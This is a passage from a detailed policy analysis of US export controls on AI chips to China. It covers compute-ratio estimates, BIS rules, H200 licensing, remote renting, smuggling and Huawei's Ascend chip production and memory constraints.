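2. They convert every type into one unit, such as Nvidia's B300, by comparing its performance with that of the reference chip.
3. They add up each side's total and divide one by the other.

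Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China, can be converted into H200 equivalents by computing power or by memory speed. The H20 can do 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200, so by computing power it equals 0.15 of an H200. It reads 4.0 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 4.8 for the H200, so by memory speed it equals 0.83. Training depends mostly on computing power, while a chip generating answers often spends more time fetching the model's parameters than calculating with them. A million H20s could therefore count as 150,000 H200s or as 830,000, depending on the work.

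Advocates can measure a chip order by number of chips or by computing power, whichever suits their argument. In 2025 the Institute for Progress opposed letting three Chinese companies receive 1.3 million H20s, an order worth over $16 billion. It said the order was more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest computing cluster. That is correct by number of chips, since Colossus had about 200,000. But the H20s would have had the computing power of about 195,000 H200s, or roughly one Colossus.

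Newer chips are also hard to convert into a common unit, because their relative performance depends on the task. The Institute for Progress found that the H200 and Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, were nearly equal for many kinds of inference, but that Blackwell was up to five times better at the kinds that suit it best. In training, Blackwell's advantage was about 1.5 times.

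Analysts also have to decide whose chips to count. Rhodium compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is. So a data centre in Malaysia counts towards China's total if a Chinese company rents it, but not towards America's if an American company does. This may be why Rhodium's ratio is the lowest of the four.

China's total compute is the smaller of the two and the better hidden, so errors in it have a large effect on the ratio. If China had a quarter more compute than the Institute for Progress assumes, the ratio would be 6.4 to one instead of eight to one. With a quarter less, it would be 10.7 to one. Nearly all the recent estimates fall within that range, so they are broadly consistent.

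A country can be far behind in total compute and still have enough to train an excellent model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this to nuclear deterrence, which requires a critical mass of weapons but not parity. When the biggest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips, CSIS judged that China could match them. This helps explain how Chinese models came within months of the frontier with an eighth of the compute.

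### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations each second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | What BIS restricted | What stayed open | What followed |
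|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both high computing power and fast links to other chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100; chipmaking machines | Equally powerful chips with slower links; renting abroad | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800; sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Much weaker chips with fast memory; renting from foreign owners | Nvidia designed the H20 |
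| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Memory built into permitted chips | Chinese chipmakers drew on stockpiles |
| January 2025 | Chip sales to most of the world, through the AI Diffusion Rule | Sales to close allies | The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 before enforcing it |
| April 2025 | The H20 | Renting from foreign owners | Washington allowed sales again that summer; Beijing discouraged purchases |
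| January 2026 | Nothing new; BIS agreed to consider sales of the H200 | Licensed H200 sales, within limits | Few deliveries until August, then $2.4 billion of sales in a quarter |
| November 2026 | Large-scale renting abroad; most chip sales to five more countries | Small-scale renting; data centres in the United States | Asian data centres began looking for American tenants |

Through 2023, BIS set limits on performance and Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. These chips were still very useful. DeepSeek used 2,048 of one such chip, the H800, to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

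Since 2025 the rules have depended more on relations between the US and China. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but in November it suspended that rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### Chips bought before the bans

Export rules can't remove chips that are already in China. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. According to the Institute for Progress, the 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 would have more than doubled China's stock of that chip, which means it had fewer than 1.3 million at the time.

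Old chips keep working, but they fall further behind each year as American companies install better ones. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, less than a third of the H200's, so High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s have about as much computing power as 3,150 H200s.

### Licensed sales of the H200

Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow the H200 to be sold to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell such a chip in China. It would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. A laboratory in the United States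 had to test samples first, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

Bringing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Some supporters of export controls expected China to import very large numbers of Nvidia H200 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible, although more buyers had licences.

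Part of the reason was that Beijing required its own import licences and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That condition was hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still carried a presumption against sales to Chinese companies in other countries.

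Sales then rose. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $25,000–30,000 each, that is 80,000–96,000 chips, about 3% of the number in the Council's scenario.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

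### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The chips stayed in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, and the developers exchanged data with them over a network. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

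According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. BIS reaffirmed this in May 2026, but a Chinese company could still use the chips by renting data centre capacity from a foreign owner.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, BIS began studying how Chinese companies rented chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia acted before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by early November, the company was requiring its cloud partners abroad to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers.

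The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It carries the bureau's name, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing power to such companies.

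Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a developer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. The threshold is far too low for training a frontier model, but a company could still run modest experiments or serve some customers below it.

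The rule is not a complete ban:

- BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already had large Chinese tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.
- Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show. This helps companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance more than Moonshot. To enforce the distinction, someone has to know what a rented chip is calculating.
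- Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, point out.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent. A bank in São Paulo could therefore face more paperwork if it bought new Nvidia servers to run a Chinese model than if it rented the servers from Amazon.

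The first market reaction was modest. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, on an index kept by the company Liquid Compute. Its chief executive said Asian data centres were trying to find US buyers for their capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). If Chinese tenants have to leave, American ones may take over much of the space. But most existing Chinese tenants still had until February, so the price did not yet show the rule's full effect.

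### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling are the least certain part of China's total. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. They also find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade statistics for 2026.

Nanos and colleagues first point to trade records, in which the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI servers because the average price on some routes is $350,000–450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

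The $11 billion in servers would account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would need about 0.3–0.4 gigawatts, assuming 1.5–2 kilowatts per chip with cooling. The remainder must come from earlier years or be based on evidence that SemiAnalysis has not published. SemiAnalysis also sells its supply-chain data, so it has a reason to advertise a dramatic finding.

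Large-scale smuggling is nevertheless hard to deny. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a strong interest in playing it down, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had come to believe computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. If the $11 billion figure is even half right, smugglers brought in more than twice as much in 2026 as Nvidia sold under licence in its best quarter.

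Enforcement has been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers, has faced investigations into whether its chips reached China. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies they did. Rhodium describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. On 23 November, after the story had become a public scandal, the department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply them.

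Suppliers have become more cautious since then. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. Even before that, Downing reported that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on China's black market and that the price was surging. Smuggled chips were evidently still available, but they were expensive.

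### What Congress may add

Congress could make some of these restrictions harder for a president to reverse. As of 3 December, it was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, and its members were waiting for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Nanos and colleagues are watching two other proposals: the Remote Access Security Act, which would put remote access under export-control law, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking tools. BIS is taking comments on its November rule until 19 January 2027 and can still change it.

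### The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

The most direct evidence that controls slow Chinese developers is a Reuters investigation, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published in The Business Times on 26 November. According to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date.

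These people spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge how much they knew or what they wanted. Someone close to Z.ai might prefer to blame the US government for a delay that had other causes. Someone close to Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to discourage enforcement, although a company preparing to sell shares probably wouldn't want investors to hear that its next model could be late.

Some of their claims are better supported than others. Anyone can confirm that GLM-5.5 has not come out, and two people said it was due in November. Only one of them explained the delay, attributing it partly to American companies having become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule can't have caused much of that delay, because it took effect in the month the model was due. The same person expected the rule to delay the model further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

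Z.ai kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which extends an earlier 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says design changes make GLM-5.4 as capable as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the company can make progress with a smaller model while the larger one is on hold.

Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened. It is unclear what counts as a major release, since Kimi K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro came out only three months apart. Smaller updates might continue even after a cut-off.

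If major releases did slow down that much, Moonshot's average lag would grow even with each new model as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a model is three months behind when it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag reaches nine months just before the next one and averages six, while with 12 months it reaches 15 and averages nine. Moonshot would then fail the capability test for most of the year, though a customer could switch to another Chinese developer with a newer model.

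### Do the controls backfire?

Huang has argued for years that Washington should let Nvidia compete in China. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and their money and engineering work will help companies such as Huawei improve. If the developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they stay dependent on American technology, and Washington can use that dependence later.

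Anthropic wants Washington to tighten export controls before AI models can build their successors without human help. According to Rhodium, Anthropic also argues that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too.

Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips in a single quarter. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes Huang's long effort to stay welcome in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that such sales could continue. Anthropic competes with the developers that the controls would slow.

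Each argument also has a weak point. Huang has said China is "right behind us" in AI computing. If Chinese chips were that close, developers could soon do without Nvidia, and selling to them would create little lasting dependence. Anthropic's argument depends on Washington enforcing the next set of controls much better than it enforced the last.

There is strong evidence that chip shortages hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that a lack of money never had been. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly made similar complaints. All three companies want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, but Alibaba also warned its investors of slower growth, and a false warning could have harmed the company.

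Rhodium's forecasts suggest that stricter export controls would leave China with about 40% less compute in 2027. If Washington allows Chinese companies to rent from American cloud providers, Rhodium expects America's compute lead to peak at seven to one that year. If Washington instead stops unlicensed renting, smuggling and H200 sales, Rhodium expects the lead to reach 12 to one. The 40% figure assumes the same American total in both cases (1 − 7/12 ≈ 0.42).

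There is also evidence that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient designs in China's open models. The timing alone does not prove that the controls sped up production, though Nvidia's loss of market share in China also supports that explanation.

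The H200 episode is the best test so far of whether looser controls would reverse this. Washington allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Beijing let in almost none of the chips for seven months, and then wanted most of them kept outside the mainland. China's leaders were evidently willing to leave their own developers short of compute to protect the market for Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress had predicted that H200 sales would add to China's compute and do little to slow its pursuit of self-reliance, and both predictions look right.

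Huang's argument would have been stronger in 2022, when Chinese developers had little reason to leave Nvidia. They now know that Washington can ban a chip, allow it and ban it again within about a year, so they will want a Chinese alternative even while American chips are on sale. The controls probably sped up China's search for substitutes, but lifting them would not end it.

So far the controls have limited the number of customers Chinese companies can serve more than the quality of their models. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when Washington blocked the H20, argued that such measures might gain time but were not a strategy. The November rule could gain more time than earlier ones because it affects the chips that Chinese developers use for training abroad. It won't be properly tested until after 17 February 2027, when data centres that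 want to keep large Chinese tenants will need a licence.

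## Whether Chinese-made chips can close the compute gap

If renting abroad gets harder after February 2027, Chinese developers will need more chips made at home. Most of those come from Huawei, which designs the Ascend line. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends that year, with as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies were already renting more than that abroad, the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The article's forecast, made weeks before the new American rule, was 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei would need about two years at its 2026 rate to replace that increase alone.

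A chip design becomes usable compute in several steps. A factory prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant joins the working dies to memory. Engineers wire thousands of these packages together, and programmers write software that uses them efficiently. China is behind at every step, but memory is the most urgent problem.

### Printing the circuits

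SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's newest chips. Export controls keep it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses to print finer detail. SMIC instead uses an older kind of light and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this two-to-one advantage through 2030, since China probably won't have comparable machines of its own by then.

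The share of dies that work is called the yield. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. With D defects per square millimetre and a die of area A,

yield ≈ e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950. Huawei probably shrank the dies so that more of them would work. The 70% is an assumption, so these percentages illustrate the effect of die size and do not measure SMIC's actual yields.

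Even with yields that poor, SMIC could make enough dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the 950's size, and at a 35% yield about 50 of them would work. Each Ascend needs two, so 1.5 million chips would take around 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's advanced capacity. Phone chips and other customers need much of the rest, but Huawei could still increase Ascend production before running out of wafers.

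### The memory shortage

Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Huawei has been using them up ever since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It divides that year's production as follows:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
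| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16% of the chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, but smuggling matters less than the stockpile of foreign memory. A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s are equivalent to roughly 540,000 H100s. The 910Cs, which depend on foreign memory that is running out, provide the equivalent of another 340,000, nearly two-fifths of the year's total.

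SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to be processing 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce chips with about as much compute as one million H100s in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's output would rise from the equivalent of 23 million H100s to nearly 100 million.

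Smuggling more memory would help Huawei, but not enough to close the gap. If it smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei may do better to build more chips like the 950PR, which has slower memory and is designed for reading a customer's prompt. Reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation but depends less on memory than writing the answer. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with slow memory, though a bad enough memory shortage could change them.

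The shortage is already pushing up prices. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026) reported in September that Chinese chipmakers had raised prices by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The table gives theoretical peak performance in quadrillions of four-bit operations per second. The figures for future chips come from the companies' plans and Epoch AI's estimates.

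| Chip | Arrival | Computing power | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | On sale | 13.5 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | About 4 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | About 38 | About 31 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | About 8 | 14.4 |

Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the computing power of Huawei's 950DT. In eight-bit work, the 950DT has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips had doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, chips from a company four years behind would have about one-seventh the performance (2^(4/1.43) ≈ 7), which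 is consistent with the gap between the 950DT and the B300.

Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027, which is Rubin's 35 divided by the Ascend 950's 2. But *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved up the planned release of its next chip for training and generating answers, the 960DT, from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first. Huawei says each 960 will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. If so, the gap in 2027 will be closer to nine times. By late 2028 it could fall to about five times, unless Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, ships on time that year and widens it again.

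A faster chip does not necessarily give China more total compute. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors in the same area, so Huawei has to get most of its planned improvement by putting more or larger dies into each package. Those dies also need more memory. If a chip with twice the computing power uses twice the memory, a fixed supply of memory is enough for only half as many chips, and total compute stays the same. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports earlier dates for Ascend chips along with Huawei's admission that supply cannot keep up.

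Huawei's chips look closer to Nvidia's on memory speed, which matters most for generating answers, than on computing power. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, but the 950DT offers less than a third as much computing power per dollar. On that basis, the 950DT is reasonable for serving customers but poor for training. Even measured by memory speed, though, Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory would support total chip output equal to only 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

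### An older forecast, checked

In the best-known forecast of Huawei's output, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the company to produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even these shares depended on Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The Council called these assumptions "very aggressive" because the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate.

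Huawei met the Council's 2025 projection of 800,000 chips, according to a later estimate by Epoch AI. That is roughly three to four times the 200,000–300,000 that SemiAnalysis had thought possible, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.5 million chips is below the Council's two million but above Huawei's reported plan. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, Epoch AI's estimate amounts to about three million dies.

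Forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but the Council's percentages held up because Nvidia grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6% at the top of its margin of error. The Institute for Progress is more pessimistic, putting Huawei at 1–2% of American production, according to Feith. The Council's figure of 2% for 2027 is still a forecast, and it assumes Huawei will make four million chips. Huawei doesn't appear to have enough memory to make that many, and it might not reach 2% either if Nvidia grows as planned.

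Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce, which would leave its Chinese rivals with the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in 2026. These rivals include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba's T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX. According to DIGITIMES, Iluvatar has published tests in which its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, but the company chose those measures itself, so they are weak evidence of the chip's general performance. These companies also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory, so some of their growth over the next few years will reduce Huawei's.

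### Linking the chips and programming them

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that all can send data at full speed at once. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192. On paper, the full system has the computing power of about 1,200 Nvidia B300s.

How much of this computing power a customer can use depends on the workload. In the SuperPoD, neighbouring chips have fast connections, while data for distant ones passes through shared links that can become congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit the design fairly well, because a developer can spread their many parts over many chips. But the system needs more electricity and has more parts that can fail, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it handles heavy traffic. Epoch AI considers networking the area where Huawei is most competitive.

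Software can matter as much as hardware. On one type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Most AI programmers have learned Nvidia's system, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia.

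Huawei has since worked to make its chips easier to program. In an announcement for a 2026 trade show in Barcelona, it said it had published all of CANN's code and made CANN work with PyTorch and other common tools. The Ascend 950 also supports the programming style that CUDA is built on. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's CANN software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can. Both could be right, because DeepSeek's engineers can write code close to the hardware and so can work with tools that would be too difficult for an ordinary company's software team. If DeepSeek keeps publishing its fixes,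 other developers will need less of that skill.

### Which models Chinese chips have trained

Running a model is easier to move to new chips than training one. A company can split its customers' requests among many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others carry on. In training, thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at the first and were struggling with the second. Developers' use of Chinese chips fits that description:

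| Model | What Chinese chips have done |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Running only |
| DeepSeek R2 | A failed attempt at training |
| DeepSeek V4 | Running, and post-training by another team |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Running, with heavy public traffic |
| MiniMax M4 | Running |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 | All of the training |
| China Telecom Xing4.1-Preview | All of the training |
| DeepSeek V5 | Training planned for 2027 |

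Huawei's chips began running DeepSeek's models on a large scale around the Spring Festival of 2025, according to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). The table omits Moonshot's Kimi K3 because Stanciuc linked that model to Nvidia chips rented overseas.

*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs that, according to the Shenzhen government, adjusted all of V4's parameters. DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model, so the result doesn't show that Ascends can handle pre-training. It also doesn't show that tens of thousands of Ascends can work together for months, because the cluster had only roughly the computing power of 800 H100s.

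LongCat 2.0, which many developers adopted, is better evidence. DeepSeek V5 would be a harder test because DeepSeek will want it to compete with the best models. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a report of the plan from STAR Market Daily, which cited several people in the industry. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the "core training hardware", which doesn't rule out using some Nvidia chips too. If V5 is trained this way and comes within a few months of the frontier, it would largely meet the independence test on chips. If DeepSeek returns to Nvidia, as it did with R2, that would suggest that Huawei's problems with training go beyond unfamiliar software.

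### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's forecasts from December 2026 run to 2030. They compare a looser policy, which lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers, with strict enforcement against renting, smuggling and H200 sales. Rhodium combined each policy with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. The table shows the forecast ratio of American to Chinese compute.

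| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser dealings | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the United States takes a looser approach to China, its lead in computing power shrinks after 2027 regardless of how many chips Chinese factories make. The lead first doubles from six times to twelve under strict enforcement of export controls, then grows further or shrinks depending on Chinese chip production. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

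The policy decides the result in 2027 because Chinese factories can't add much by then. To see why domestic production matters so much more by 2030, set America's compute in that year at 100 in every case. The ratios then imply these Chinese totals:

| American policy | Weak Chinese production | Strong Chinese production | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser dealings | 100/5 = 20 | 100/3 ≈ 33 | 13 |
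| Strict enforcement | 100/17 ≈ 6 | 100/5 = 20 | 14 |

Strong production adds about the same amount under either policy. But with strict enforcement China starts from only six, so the extra 14 more than triples its compute. With looser dealings it starts from 20, and an extra 13 raises the total by two-thirds. In general,

America's lead = A / (F + D),

where A is American compute, F is the foreign compute that Chinese companies can use and D is what they have from Chinese factories. The smaller F gets, the more the lead depends on D. Foreign access is just as valuable in absolute terms, since moving from strict to looser dealings also adds 13 or 14 to China's total.

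The looser scenario may slightly overstate America's lead, because Rhodium's American total includes chips that Chinese companies rent in the United States. If 14 of China's 20 units were rented chips in American data centres, Americans would have 86 of their 100 units left, and their lead would be 4.3 times instead of five.

The strong production case would be hard to achieve. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's memory makers process 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12–18 million H100s' worth of compute in 2030. Suppose that Nvidia's output stays at 100 million H100s' worth a year from 2028 to 2030, and that three-quarters goes to the United States. America would add 225 million in three years, so China would have to add 45 million to keep the ratio at five to one. Huawei would supply at most 18 million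 of those in 2030, and far less in each of the two previous years. Other Chinese chipmakers would add some, but so would Google and other American companies that design their own chips. Under strict enforcement, America's lead in 2030 would therefore probably be well above five to one.

### Electricity and speed of construction

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), rates China ahead in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud infrastructure. A country can use only as many chips as it can both obtain and power, so how much this advantage helps China depends on whether chips or electricity runs out first.

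American companies can get chips, so for them power is often the harder part. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said that "power rules everything right now". The paper models a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China, and finds that a year's delay would cost an American operator about $550 million, or 5.5% of the data centre's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $441 million.

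Chip supply limits China's compute more than electricity or data centres do. Even at two kilowatts each, a generous allowance that includes cooling, the 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 would need only three gigawatts. Alibaba alone had been planning more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Building power stations or data centres faster would not add compute while Huawei lacks the memory to make more chips.

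Cheap power helps China offset the cost of running inefficient chips. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, electricity costs less than 5% of an American data centre's revenue. If Chinese chips used three times as much power for the same work, that share would rise to 15%, but electricity at half the American price would cut it to 7.5%. A Chinese operator could afford that if it had enough chips.

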